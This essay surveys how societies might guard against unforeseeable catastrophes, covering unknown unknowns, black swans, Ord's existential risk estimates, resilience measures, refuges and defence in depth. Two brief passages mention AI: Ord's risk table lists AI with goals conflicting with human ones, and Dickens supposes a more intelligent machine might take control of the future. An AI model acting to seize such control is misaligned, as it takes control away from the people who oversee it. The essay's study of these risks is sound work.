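# Preventing Unforeseeable Catastrophes by Protecting the Status Quo

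## Unforeseeable catastrophes and what protecting the status quo means

An unforeseeable catastrophe is a disaster whose source and scale nobody could describe well enough in advance to plan for it specifically. Most disaster planning starts from a list of threats, such as floods, epidemics, reactor accidents and wars. Planners estimate how likely and how bad each one is, then buy suitable defences. An unlisted threat gets no estimate and no defence of its own. Philosophers, economists and students of risk have asked whether a society can do anything sensible about such threats. One answer is to protect the status quo, the existing state of society, with policies that don't depend on forecasting what will strike it.

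Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, does not fit the definition of an unforeseeable catastrophe. Boin, Comfort and Demchak (2010), who study how governments cope with disasters, call it "a predicted disaster". The city had levees, pumping stations and canals to keep the water out, and they failed. They infer that a society that cannot handle a flood it expected will suffer more from a surprise, such as the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 or the 2008 earthquake in China. But even those surprises were familiar kinds of event, because people knew that earthquakes happen even though they could not predict the day. The harder cases are events of a kind that people had not thought of.

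### Three degrees of ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" only for measurable uncertainty. With risk, the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar cases can be worked out by calculation or from past statistics. An insurer can pool these cases and predict the total loss fairly well, even though it cannot predict any single loss. When a situation is nearly unique, there is no group of similar cases to count, and Knight called this "uncertainty".

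A second pair of terms, "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns", divides up the uncertainty that lies beyond measurable risk. Engineers were already making this distinction in the 1950s, according to Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), but the phrases became famous when Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used them at a press briefing in 2002. In his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, Rumsfeld explains that known unknowns are gaps in our knowledge that we know exist, such as the exact extent of Iran's nuclear weapons programme, while unknown unknowns are gaps that we do not know exist. Applied to threats, a known unknown is a threat that somebody has identified but whose probability or severity is uncertain, and an unknown unknown is a threat that no decision-maker has thought of.

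The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of a century of hazards, gives dated examples for all three degrees. Asbestos has been a measurable risk since 1965 because doctors know which diseases it causes and how often. Antibiotics in animal feed have been a known unknown since 1969, when scientists could see that resistance might spread to people but could not say how probable that was. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, but before 1974 that harm was an unknown unknown. Regulators had no estimate of it because they had no idea it existed.

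*Beyond Uncertainty*, by the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, illustrates how this affects a decision with the example of a conservationist who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or go on uprooting it by hand. She draws a table with a row for each option and a column for each of two possible states of the world, one in which the moth eats the pear and one in which it does not. She does not know which column is true, so she faces a known unknown. Under standard decision theory, she should guess a probability for each column, multiply it by the value of the outcome there, and add up the results for each option. But her table lacks a column in which the moth eats native plants and becomes a pest itself, so the sum leaves out that outcome however carefully she sets the two probabilities. She could add a column headed "something else",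 but then she would have to put a value on an outcome that she cannot describe.

Australians did release such a moth in the 1920s, and it eradicated the cactus. Some of the country's other imported pest controls turned out much worse.

Steele and Stefánsson call the conservationist's condition limited awareness. They do not think it leaves her helpless, since people learn which situations tend to produce surprises. For instance, storing captured carbon dioxide underground is fairly new, and the history of innovation suggests that it could have consequences nobody is yet aware of. People can reasonably expect a surprise without knowing what it will be, and any case for acting against unidentified threats depends on their being able to do so.

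Writers use these terms differently. Econbrowser's *On Known Unknowns and Unknowns Unknowns* (2019) describes a World Bank framework in which "known unknowns" are risks with a known distribution, the kind Knight called measurable. Rumsfeld's Iranian example would not count as a known unknown under that definition.

### Black swans, and who is surprised

The best-known term in the field is "black swan", which the essayist and trader Nassim Taleb defines in *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. A black swan is an event that lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact, and people afterwards make up explanations that make it seem predictable. The category overlaps with unforeseeable catastrophes but also includes welcome events, such as the spread of the Internet, which is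 one of Taleb's examples.

Risk analysts disagree about how broadly to apply the term "black swan". Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, applies it to any extreme event that surprises people relative to what they know or believe. This includes unknown unknowns, events known to others but not to the people concerned, and events that analysts had considered but dismissed as too improbable. Haugen and Vinnem (2015) would restrict it to unknown unknowns, because they think the broader use leads to bad risk management. Their concern has some merit. If a warning was in another department's files, the remedy is to read those files, and a label suggesting that nobody could have known would excuse the failure to do so.

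Whether an event is a surprise depends on the observer. Taleb points out that the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators. *Dragons, black swans and decisions* (2020) observes that actual black swans may have surprised the Dutch navigator Willem de Vlamingh in 1697, but not the inhabitants of Australia. For public policy, the relevant observer is the decision-maker. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, scientists had already discovered that human activity could warm the climate through the greenhouse effect, but Steele and Stefánsson note that this played no part in the choice between hydropower and imported coal.

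Whether a catastrophe is foreseeable depends on the date as much as on the observer. The Environment Agency classes mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, as a case of ignorance before 1959, and by 1965 it was a known risk. Even an expert's idea may not change what a profession takes seriously. According to the EA Forum's *Unknown existential risk*, when Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, other nuclear scientists dismissed the possibility of getting energy from the atom. The first atomic bombs followed little more than a decade later. Later knowledge can also rule out a feared catastrophe. Before the first atomic test, some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, still counts it as a risk at the time because people have to decide on the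 evidence they have.

Whether an event counts as unforeseeable also depends largely on how specifically one describes it. Sinclair-Desgagné (2023), in *Mining for Unknown Unknowns*, defines unknown unknowns as relevant future contingencies that lack a description beforehand, and cites Covid-19 as a reminder of them. That example is doubtful. Bostrom had included natural disease on his list in 2002 and given reasons why a global pandemic might be likelier than ever, including travel and city life. Although the particular virus was new, a pandemic was a known unknown, and governments could have prepared for one.

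Calling a harm unforeseen does little to show that it was unforeseeable. In some of the Environment Agency's cases, nobody could have foreseen the harm, but in others, officials ignored prominent warnings that came late. Only the first group supports a policy for unforeseeable harms.

### Prevention, relief and recovery

UNDRR's *Definition*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, limits prevention to measures that avoid disaster risks altogether, such as a dam that eliminates a flood risk or a rule against settling in a high-risk zone. The same vocabulary, reproduced in PreventionWeb's *Disasters from A to Z*, separately defines preparedness as the knowledge and capacity to anticipate, respond to and recover from disasters. The Environment Agency instead uses "prevention" for action against known risks and "precaution" for action against surprises.

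Neither convention suits a threat that nobody has identified. Engineers can choose a site for a dam once they know the river, but most of what a society can do before an unknown threat strikes is closer to preparedness. The argument about unforeseeable catastrophes therefore requires a broad definition of prevention that includes preparedness. Prevention here means spending or action before a disaster that makes it less likely or less harmful, while relief means spending or action after a disaster to help victims and rebuild. For example, filling a grain store in a good year is prevention, and handing out the grain in a famine is relief.

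The severity of a disaster is a separate question from how well anyone foresaw it. Bostrom (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose adverse outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity ("endurable" or "terminal"), and existential risks are both global and terminal. A world war with conventional weapons would be horrible, and so would a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, but Bostrom classes both as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. He adds that they could still be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted peoples.

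The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic reason for treating the line between existential and lesser catastrophes as important, in a passage quoted in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and only the second war would take away all the history still to come. The exact boundary remains in dispute. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) surveys rival definitions and considers, among other questions, whether the loss should be defined in terms of expected value or potential.

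Whether a threat was foreseen is a separate question from whether it is existential. Nuclear war is a familiar threat that might be existential, while the ozone hole was a surprise from which recovery was possible. Bostrom's list of ways to go extinct includes a catch-all entry, "Something unforeseen", because he thinks it would be foolish to be confident that people have already thought of every significant risk. A case for protection against the unforeseeable covers that entry as well as many surprises that humanity would survive.

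### Two meanings of protecting the status quo

The status quo is society's existing population, institutions, and ability to function and correct mistakes. People who speak of protecting it may mean either of two policies.

One is to make society able to withstand shocks, through reserves, refuges, broad detection systems and variety. The Environment Agency recommends robust, diverse and adaptable technologies, with fewer "monopolies" like those asbestos and CFCs once held, so that a surprise in one technology does less damage. Such measures are threat-independent protection, meaning they should reduce harm from many threats, including unidentified ones.

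The other policy is to restrict change by slowing, licensing or forbidding new activities because their dangers are not yet known. Society tries to avoid causing the shock at all. For example, a regulator can keep a drug off the market until its maker proves it safe, without having to identify the harm it might do.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky developed an influential version of this contrast. As quoted in the essay *Carrying the Fire*, he defined anticipation as an effort by "a central mind" to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage, and resilience as the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers once they have appeared. His terms fit the two policies only roughly, because a ban on everything new involves less prediction than "anticipation" suggests, and people must build a reserve well before they need it. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky argued that resilience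 is usually the better strategy and that avoiding change carries a high risk of its own. But Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, held that where the slightest error could bring catastrophe, society would have to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover.

Neither policy means defending every current law, or any current injustice. A society's ability to correct mistakes is one of the things to protect, and a government would damage it by making current errors permanent. Writers on existential risk have their own reason to oppose keeping the status quo unchanged. Bostrom (2013) describes present human lives as often marred by disease, poverty and injustice, and he counts permanent stagnation as one form of existential catastrophe.

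### The argument in four premises

In a newspaper essay about the official inquiry into September 11, Taleb (2004), in *Learning to Expect the Unexpected*, wrote that investigators should look for general lessons instead of ways to stop one particular surprise, since nobody can tell what will produce the next. Turning that thought into a policy of protecting the status quo takes four premises:

1. A substantial part of the danger facing society comes from sources that nobody has identified.
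2. Some measures reduce the harm without anyone having to identify the threat first.
3. The existing order is worth protecting.
4. Institutions can be brought to pay for prevention whose success produces no visible event.

If all four hold, society should spend something on protection against threats it cannot identify, and can expect to keep doing so. How much it should spend is a separate question, because "substantial", "some" and "worth" are all matters of degree.

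If the first premise were false and nearly all the danger came from known sources, ordinary risk management would be enough. A government could buy vaccines against known viruses and build levees along rivers known to flood. A general-purpose reserve would be worth its cost only if it helped enough against known threats.

Without the second premise, people could be right about how much they don't know and still have nothing useful to do about it. It would then make sense to spend on identified threats, or on research that might turn unknown unknowns into known ones.

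Restricting change requires a stronger version of the third premise than helping society withstand shocks does. Helping society withstand shocks is justified if a collapse would be worse than carrying on. Even a severe critic of present institutions can accept that, since reformers also need working hospitals and food supplies. Restricting change is justified only if what it preserves is worth more than the improvements it delays. Some philosophers would support that claim by preferring existing valuable things to equal or better replacements, a view called value conservatism. If even the weaker claim were false, protection would only prolong an order that people would be better off losing.

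The fourth premise is about what will happen, not what should. If only this premise were false, the other three would still give a society good reason to protect itself, but its governments would refuse the expense or let the reserves run down. Part of the difficulty, according to the European Environment Agency, is that the costs of preventive action are usually tangible and short term, and it is clear who bears them, while the costs of failing to act are vaguer, more widely spread and later. Taleb made a similar complaint in 2004, that "our system of rewards is not adapted to black swans." Anyone who accepted only the first three premises would have to change how institutions reward their members, or find someone other than a government to pay.

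## How much of the danger is still unidentified

Nobody can check the first premise directly, because listing the unidentified threats would require identifying them. The evidence has to come from how often threats have surprised people in the past and whether the causes of those surprises remain.

Writers on extinction have long included unidentified threats in their lists. Leslie (1996), in *The End of the World*, listed "something-we-know-not-what", which he expected to be a nasty surprise caused by technological advance, as the Antarctic ozone hole was. *Apocalypse sooner or later*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, reproduces his list, in which this entry comes ninth, just after annihilation by extraterrestrials. Bostrom ranked ways to go extinct roughly by probability and put his catch-all entry seventh, behind nuclear war and engineered disease but ahead of natural disease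 and asteroids. He meant the ranking as a starting point for discussion, and neither philosopher gave a numerical probability for the unidentified threats.

### From recent threats to undiscovered ones

Dickens (2020), in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, turned this thought into an argument. Its first premise is that nature has posed little danger to the species as a whole. The philosopher Toby Ord gave the evidence for this in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. Homo sapiens has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been 0.99 multiplied by itself 2,000 times, or about two in a billion. The natural risk must therefore have been far lower than 1% per century. This reasoning covers undiscovered natural threats, since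 they would have killed people whether or not anyone knew about them. It doesn't cover dangers people have created recently, or disasters smaller than extinction.

Dickens then turns to the dangers that people have created. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord imagined asking the scientists of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. They would have missed most of the risks he now considers serious, including the ones he judged worst, because nobody had yet split the atom, engineered a gene or built a modern computer. The table lists some of his risk estimates, which he calls subjective, with the dates when scientists recognised each danger.

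| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's 2020 estimate for the next 100 years | When scientists recognised it |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1980, when researchers linked an impact to the end of the dinosaurs |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | After the discovery of fission in 1938 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 1980s, though the idea of man-made warming dates from 1896 |
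| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | After the first genetic engineering in the 1960s |
| Artificial intelligence (AI) with goals that conflict with human ones | 1 in 10 | 1950s |
| Other named human-caused risks | 1 in 50 | Various |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 | Not yet |

The last step is an extrapolation. Technology created the worst of the known threats and is still advancing, so the next century may bring threats worse than any on the list. Dickens gives the argument at most a 50% chance of being correct.

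Dickens says that recently discovered risks look more dangerous, but asteroids are one of the most recent discoveries in the table and have by far the lowest estimate. The highest estimates are for dangers that are themselves new, because they depend on technology that nobody had a century ago. This supports his extrapolation, which depends on technology being the source of the trend.

Some undiscovered threats may already be possible. The United States built nuclear weapons in 1945, but scientists did not realise until the early 1980s that a nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks out the sun. Dickens thinks more effort could uncover such hidden dangers, but probably not dangers that depend on a technology nobody has invented. A reader replied that people had identified the risks of advanced AI and nanotechnology before either was possible.

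### Putting a number on the unforeseen

Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from unforeseen risks, about a fifth of his 1 in 6 total. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* explains that his separate 1 in 50 estimate for "other" risks covers dystopias, nanotechnology, aliens, microbes from other planets and radical scientific experiments. These are known unknowns because people have already thought of them, so that estimate should not be counted as unforeseen risk.

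When Wiblin and colleagues asked where the 1 in 30 estimate came from, Ord said it should not be much lower because people 50 or 100 years ago would have struggled to predict today's main risks, and the few who tried did not do well. He found it harder to say why it should not be higher. Koehler suggested that a century is a short time, and Ord added that humanity had a decent chance of starting to reduce all such risks in that time. These reasons suggest the risk is neither tiny nor overwhelming, but they would support 1 in 100 about as well as 1 in 30.

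Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. For unforeseen risks, that gives a range from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 10, and even this may be too narrow. In a 2015 report that Dickens cites, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave "unknown consequences" a probability of 0.1%, about a thirtieth of Ord's figure. They still rated these ten times more likely than catastrophes from synthetic biology or nanotechnology, and only AI might have ranked higher. A 2018 survey of the field found no other estimate. The two that exist differ widely, but both place unforeseen risks near the top of the list.

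One could also estimate the total risk of extinction and subtract the known risks to find how much comes from unknown ones. The "doomsday argument" is one way to estimate the total. It uses the position of people now alive in the birth order of everyone who will ever live, and doesn't depend on identifying any particular threat. Dickens distrusts this approach because the answer depends on a prior assumption about how many people there will ever be, and nobody knows how to choose one.

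Ord's figure reflects his judgement in 2020. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he reassessed the risks from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. He thought the climate risk had fallen, the nuclear risk had risen, and the changes in pandemic and AI risk were mixed, but that none of the four had changed much. He gave no new figure for unforeseen risks.

### Whether new threats only look large

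New threats may look large simply because nobody knows much about them. Ord gives the example of an asteroid impact, which seems a very plausible way for humanity to end until our long record of survival is taken into account. We have no such record for engineered diseases. If the estimate for every new threat starts too high and falls as evidence comes in, then Dickens has extrapolated from inflated estimates.

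In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the blogger titotal (2026) simulated how the highest risk estimates could end up far too high. A simulated researcher estimated the probabilities of 100 imaginary threats, most of them extremely improbable, and ranked the results. The estimates were within a factor of 100 of the truth about two times in three. Overestimated threats tended to rise to the top, and in a typical run the top threat looked about 60,000 times more probable than it was. In another simulation, half the threats were well studied and half were speculative, with much larger errors in the speculative estimates. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one, although the well-studied threat was actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one.

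These factors depend on inputs that titotal had to guess, since nobody has data on the probabilities of extinction threats. With ten threats instead of 100, the exaggeration falls to a factor of about 1,000. But the direction of the bias is hard to dispute when the errors are large, and it favours the kind of threat that Dickens's trend depends on.

Dickens considered a simpler version of this objection and was not persuaded. He doubts that most of human history is a useful guide to a civilisation with modern technology and global connections. He also points out that the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once, so the evidence for that danger is more than a loose guess. These near misses are better evidence of catastrophic risk in general than of existential risk, because they show that a war could have started but not that it would have ended humanity's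 prospects. Bias in extinction estimates cannot explain away the measured harm from asbestos and CFCs, so the first premise can rest on surprises like these even if the existential estimates are worth very little.

Wiblin suggested to Ord that the list of threats may already be nearly complete, since AI covers computing, pandemics cover the life sciences and nuclear weapons cover physics. Dickens tried to test this idea by writing a full taxonomy of ways to go extinct. He gave up after about a dozen categories, including a worldwide loss of the motivation to reproduce, because they were too vague to assess and a proper taxonomy would have been unmanageably large. Broad categories can cover every threat and still be too general for planning, since a government that expects "something biological" does not know which vaccine to buy.

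The only objection Dickens found compelling is that unknown threats probably matter less than AI. A machine more intelligent than people might take control of the future, and a friendly one might remove most other risks, including unknown ones. Even if the objection is right, there could still be many unknown threats. Dickens was less convinced by Ord's expectation that humanity will manage risk better in future. The risk may fall because people work on unknown threats now, so the expected fall is a poor reason not to do that work.

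### Disasters that somebody foresaw

Past surprises are weaker evidence of unidentified danger than they seem, because many of them did not surprise everyone. Mueller and Stewart (2016) review some standard examples in *The curse of the Black Swan*. People had talked for years before September 11, 2001 about hijackers flying an airliner into a prominent building, and many believed that the terrorists who seized a plane in 1994 had meant to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. Analysts had considered whether Pearl Harbor might be a target before Japan attacked it in 1941. Japan had been building tsunami defences for centuries before the 2011 tsunami. Many people suggested that American house prices were a bubble before the 2008 financial crisis, although the timing and extent of the crash still came as a surprise.

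Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, who study management, use the term "predictable surprise" for a worsening problem that some people know about and that will probably become a crisis, but that decision-makers do not treat as a priority. Fixing it is usually expensive, and the benefits come later. The housing bubble fits this description well. To avoid predictable surprises, a government should act on the warnings it already has, which does not require a theory of unknown dangers.

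Hindsight makes this objection look stronger than it is. After almost any disaster, somebody can find a person who warned of it, but people also warn of many disasters that never happen, and a fair test would count those warnings too. An American official in late 2000 had the recent bombings of two embassies and a warship to think about. That official could not have worked out a date, a target or a probability from the general idea that hijackers might crash a plane into a building.

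Even so, the objection rules out most of the famous examples as support for the first premise. September 11, Pearl Harbor and the 2008 crash were known unknowns, at least to some people. There are far fewer examples of harms that nobody had described at all, like the effect of CFCs on the ozone layer before 1974. These cases show that unknown unknowns occur, but they give little support to the claim that most of the danger is unidentified.

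Mueller and Stewart also question how much of the damage comes from the surprise itself. In 1985 terrorists brought down an Air India airliner that had left Canada, killing 329 people. Relative to population, Canada's loss was about the same as America's on September 11. Canada tightened airport security and opened a police investigation, and the attack had few lasting consequences. In their view, the extreme consequences of September 11 came mostly from the American reaction. If they are right, some of the harm people blame on unforeseen events comes from decisions governments make afterwards.

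### Estimating the chance of a new kind of disaster

The Good-Turing method, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next item in a series will be of a kind that has not appeared before. It divides the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once by the total number of items so far.

In an invented example, a country has had 20 disasters: four floods, three epidemics, three earthquakes and ten one-offs, such as a dam failure and a gas leak. The chance that the next disaster will be of a new kind is then 10/20, or 50%. Each of the ten one-offs would have been new to someone who knew only about the other 19 disasters, while any of the floods, epidemics or earthquakes would have been familiar. Since half of the past disasters would have been new in this sense, it is reasonable to expect a 50% chance that the next one will be too.

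The estimate depends on how one sorts the disasters. If one groups five of the one-offs as "industrial accidents", only five remain and the estimate falls to 25%. The estimate also doesn't measure how bad the new kind of disaster will be. And the method can't be applied to existential catastrophes, because there have been none to count.

The most serious difficulty is that the method assumes the possible kinds of disaster and their likelihoods stay the same, but new technology changes them. A record of disasters that stops in 1940 contains no accidents at nuclear power stations, and a longer record would not have helped, because no such stations existed yet. When inventors are adding new kinds of disaster, the share of one-offs in the past can underestimate how much of the danger is still unidentified. If innovation slowed down or safety improved, it could be an overestimate.

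It is easier to estimate how many threats remain undiscovered when their source is stable, as it is with asteroids. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord said that astronomers think there are about 920 asteroids between one and ten kilometres across that could threaten the Earth, and that they have found about 95% of them. They estimate how many are missing from the rate at which they find new ones. Ord suggested plotting the discovery of existential risks over time in the same way, and he saw no particular sign that new ones were running out. But a slowdown would be less reassuring than it is for asteroids, because a new invention can add a threat even after discoveries have stopped.

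### Searching for unknown unknowns

Sinclair-Desgagné proposes a systematic search that uses formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics for grouping objects by the properties they share. It starts with a table that has a row for each object, a column for each property, and a cross wherever people know that the object has the property. The searcher then makes a negative of the table by marking only the cells that were blank, looks in it for groups of objects that lack the same properties, and asks whether each object might have each of those properties after all. If an object does turn out to have one, Sinclair-Desgagné calls that pair of object and property a "seed", because it may lead to further discoveries.

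Suppose a regulator in 1970 had made such a table, with chemicals down the side and types of harm along the top. The blank cell for CFCs and ozone damage would have been one of the places to look, but only if someone had thought to include a column for ozone damage.

Sinclair-Desgagné proves that every seed lies in the negative table. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since a new link between a known object and a known property can only appear in a cell that was blank. His small example shows how much the search can miss. The original table has three objects, three properties and four blank cells. Later discoveries add two objects, one property and six new links, but only one of those links fills an original blank. The searcher could reach the other five only by following up that seed. The method also gives no probabilities, so people still have to decide which blanks are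 worth investigating, and a realistic table could have a great many. Sinclair-Desgagné leaves open whether the method will prove fruitful in practice, but for now it offers a disciplined way to ask whether a familiar thing might have a familiar kind of effect that nobody has checked.

Searching also takes effort away from known threats. A contributor to an online discussion of extinction risks explored this with a simple game. It has 100 possible extinction events, grouped into categories, some of them hidden. Each turn carries a small chance that one of the remaining events happens. The player can use two turns to uncover a hidden category or one turn to eliminate a visible one. In an extreme version with 82 hidden categories of one event each, the player needs 264 turns to remove every threat and uses 164 of them (62%) to uncover categories. The game's inventor thinks a player would have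 a strong incentive to search in the early turns.

The extreme version supports the opposite conclusion, because a hidden category takes three turns to remove, two to uncover it and one to eliminate it, while a visible one takes a single turn. The player should therefore deal with the visible threats first, unless the hidden categories are on average more than three times as dangerous. Searching is also easier in the game than in reality, because two turns always uncover something. A real search for unknown unknowns could go on for years and find nothing, and the searchers would not know whether they had missed a threat or there was none to find.

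## Protections that work without knowing the threat

A society can reduce a threat without identifying it. Disasters with very different causes often do damage in the same few ways, such as spreading from person to person or leaving survivors without food. A measure that blocks one of these ways helps against every disaster that depends on it, including disasters nobody has described. If a government had built up a large grain reserve in 1970 to get through bad harvests, the same grain would have fed people in a nuclear winter, a danger scientists had not yet recognised.

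The second premise doesn't require any single measure to work against every threat. A measure can be worth having even if it does nothing against most of them. But planners still need a way to find the steps that many threats share.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, suggest looking for weaknesses in society as well as dangers outside it. They write existential risk as a product:

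risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Risk is the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. The hazard is the external source of danger, vulnerability is a weakness that makes people more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is the extent to which the two meet. For example, an earthquake is a risk only if buildings or institutions in an earthquake zone would fail when it struck. Reducing any of the three factors reduces the risk, so stronger buildings help even if nobody can predict the earthquake.

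Many of the weaknesses that could turn an unforeseen hazard into a catastrophe already exist, so people can inspect them without knowing the hazard. Liu and colleagues list centralised electricity grids, security flaws in widely used computer chips, nuclear forces ready to launch on a warning that may be false, and the world's dependence on a few staple crops.

Protecting something without knowing the threat is difficult because most weaknesses are specific to particular threats. A heavy brick house withstands fire well but earthquakes badly, so an inspector who didn't know which hazards it faced couldn't say whether to replace it. This approach works best for things people need in nearly any disaster, such as food, power and communications.

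Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, add good group decision-making to that list. They compare it to a tightrope walker's pole, which helps the walker recover from either a gust of wind or a stumble. In experiments they review, some small groups did better than others across tasks as different as negotiation and mathematics, and a single factor explained 43% of the variation in performance. How members interacted mattered more than how skilled each one was. These results are weak evidence about how a government would handle a catastrophe, but almost every response to a disaster depends on people making decisions together.

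### Margins and barriers

In *Existential Risks: Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy* (2015), the philosopher Karim Jebari takes his approach from engineers, who expect systems to fail in ways they have not predicted. He is concerned with "black swan extinction events", meaning possible causes of extinction that are still unknown.

Probabilistic risk analysis, the usual method for assessing a complex system, starts from a list of ways the system could fail and a probability for each, so it leaves out failures nobody has thought of. Estimating the probabilities also requires many observations, which nobody has for a new technology. Jebari points out that systems such as nuclear power stations typically fail because of circumstances nobody foresaw, gaps in theory, heavier loads than the designers expected, or human error. He thinks an unknown cause of extinction could easily arise in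 the same ways. For example, an attempt to cool the planet might end in disaster because scientists understood the climate less well than they thought.

Engineers guard against unforeseen problems partly through safety factors, which are margins between what a structure can bear and what its operators allow. If calculations show that a bridge can carry 100 tons, the operators might limit it to 50, a safety factor of two. The margin helps whether the problem is bad steel, a miscalculation or a flood. Jebari suggests that the size and spread of the human population work as a safety factor against extinction, because few conceivable disasters would reach everyone.

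Jebari also counts diversity as a safety factor. Farmers tend to buy similar animals, bred to grow fast and produce tender meat, so an unknown disease could kill a large share of them. Keeping other breeds has an obvious cost, but nobody can specify the benefit, so people using conventional analysis tend to drop them. Jebari argues that any kind of diversity presumably strengthens a system, since we don't know which differences will matter. This claim is too broad, because uniformity is sometimes safer. When Baltimore burned in 1904, fire crews from other cities arrived with hoses that did not fit the local hydrants.

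Safety barriers are the other engineering method Jebari adopts. Each barrier should be enough to prevent the failure, or limit the damage, without help from the others. The barriers should be as different as possible, and independent, so that one failing doesn't cause another to fail. A medieval castle had a moat, high walls, soldiers with boiling oil and sometimes a secret way out. Lifeboats are a modern example, useful whatever sinks the ship.

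### Refuges for the last survivors

Jebari's main proposal is a refuge whose residents could repopulate the Earth if everyone outside died. Governments built Cold War shelters to protect officials, or as many citizens as possible, from blast and early fallout. Jebari's refuge would be underground, far from cities, and equipped to support its residents for decades with indoor farms, fish tanks and a small nuclear reactor, because the surface might stay uninhabitable for that long.

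People would also live in the shelter all the time. A shelter that stays empty until the alarm sounds gives little protection against a germ with a long incubation period, because some of the people entering would already be infected.

Each refuge would house about 150 people aged 18 to 40. Jebari bases this number on an estimate of how many stable relationships a person can maintain, and it is well above the roughly 80 people he thinks the species would need to survive. The state would draft residents at random, as American courts draft jurors, and replace them every year or so. New arrivals would spend at least a few weeks in quarantine. The stores would include frozen fertilised eggs for genetic variety, manuals for making basic goods, and solar cells, since people have used up many of the fuels and metals that are easy to extract.

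Jebari roughly estimates the refuge's cost from that of an Ohio-class submarine, which has a nuclear reactor and a crew of 155 and costs $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, the refuge would be far cheaper than a Moon colony. He estimates that a colony of 80 people would cost $700 billion to build and $150 billion a year to run, before the expense of making it self-sufficient. The comparison slightly favors the refuge, because he gives no running cost for it and a submarine has no means of growing food.

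Jebari wants the refuge's location to be a state secret so that desperate outsiders cannot force their way in, but the secret would be hard to keep while 150 former residents go home every year. The newcomers who replace them could also bring in a disease that incubates for longer than the quarantine. Long confinement is another hazard. The crew of Biosphere 2, an experiment in a sealed dome, suffered from depression and split into factions. Jebari answers that the first few years of operation would show how to run a refuge better, which is a fair argument for building one before anybody needs it.

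### Three layers of defence

A refuge only matters once every earlier defence has failed. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, set out the whole sequence. For humanity to die out, a disaster has to start, then spread worldwide, and then kill the last survivors or stop them from recovering. They call the defences at these points prevention, response and resilience, and use "prevention" only for keeping the disaster from starting. The probability of extinction from a given threat is

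p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the threat causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then leads to extinction. If each is 10%, the result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Halving any one of the three chances halves the overall risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which chance they can halve the most times with a given amount of money. For example, a large asteroid impact would almost certainly cause worldwide damage, and little could be done to prevent that after the impact, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food. The easy ways to reduce any one chance eventually run out, so a planner with a large enough budget should spend on reducing all three.

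The figure of 0.1% assumes that the layers fail independently. A single cause that disables both of the later layers could almost double it, even if that cause is only a tenth as likely as the failure of either layer. A war, for example, might end international co-operation and also cut off supplies to isolated communities. If such a cause has a 1% chance of occurring once a disaster has started, the chance that both layers fail is 1% + (0.99 × 1%) = 1.99%. The second term covers the other 99% of cases, in which both layers fail only by coincidence, with a chance of 10% × 10%, or 1%. The probability of extinction is a tenth of 1.99%, or 0.199%.

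A common cause also limits how much people gain by improving the layers separately:

| Chance that each later layer fails by itself | Probability of extinction if the layers are independent | Probability of extinction with a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.199% |
| 5% | 0.025% | 0.125% |

Making both later layers twice as reliable removes 75% of the risk in the independent case, but only about 37% with the common cause.

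The formula is still correct in the second case, because g and e are conditional chances. e is the chance that the last layer fails when the others already have, and the common cause raises it from 10% to about 18%. Multiplying together estimates of how each layer performs under ordinary conditions would be a mistake.

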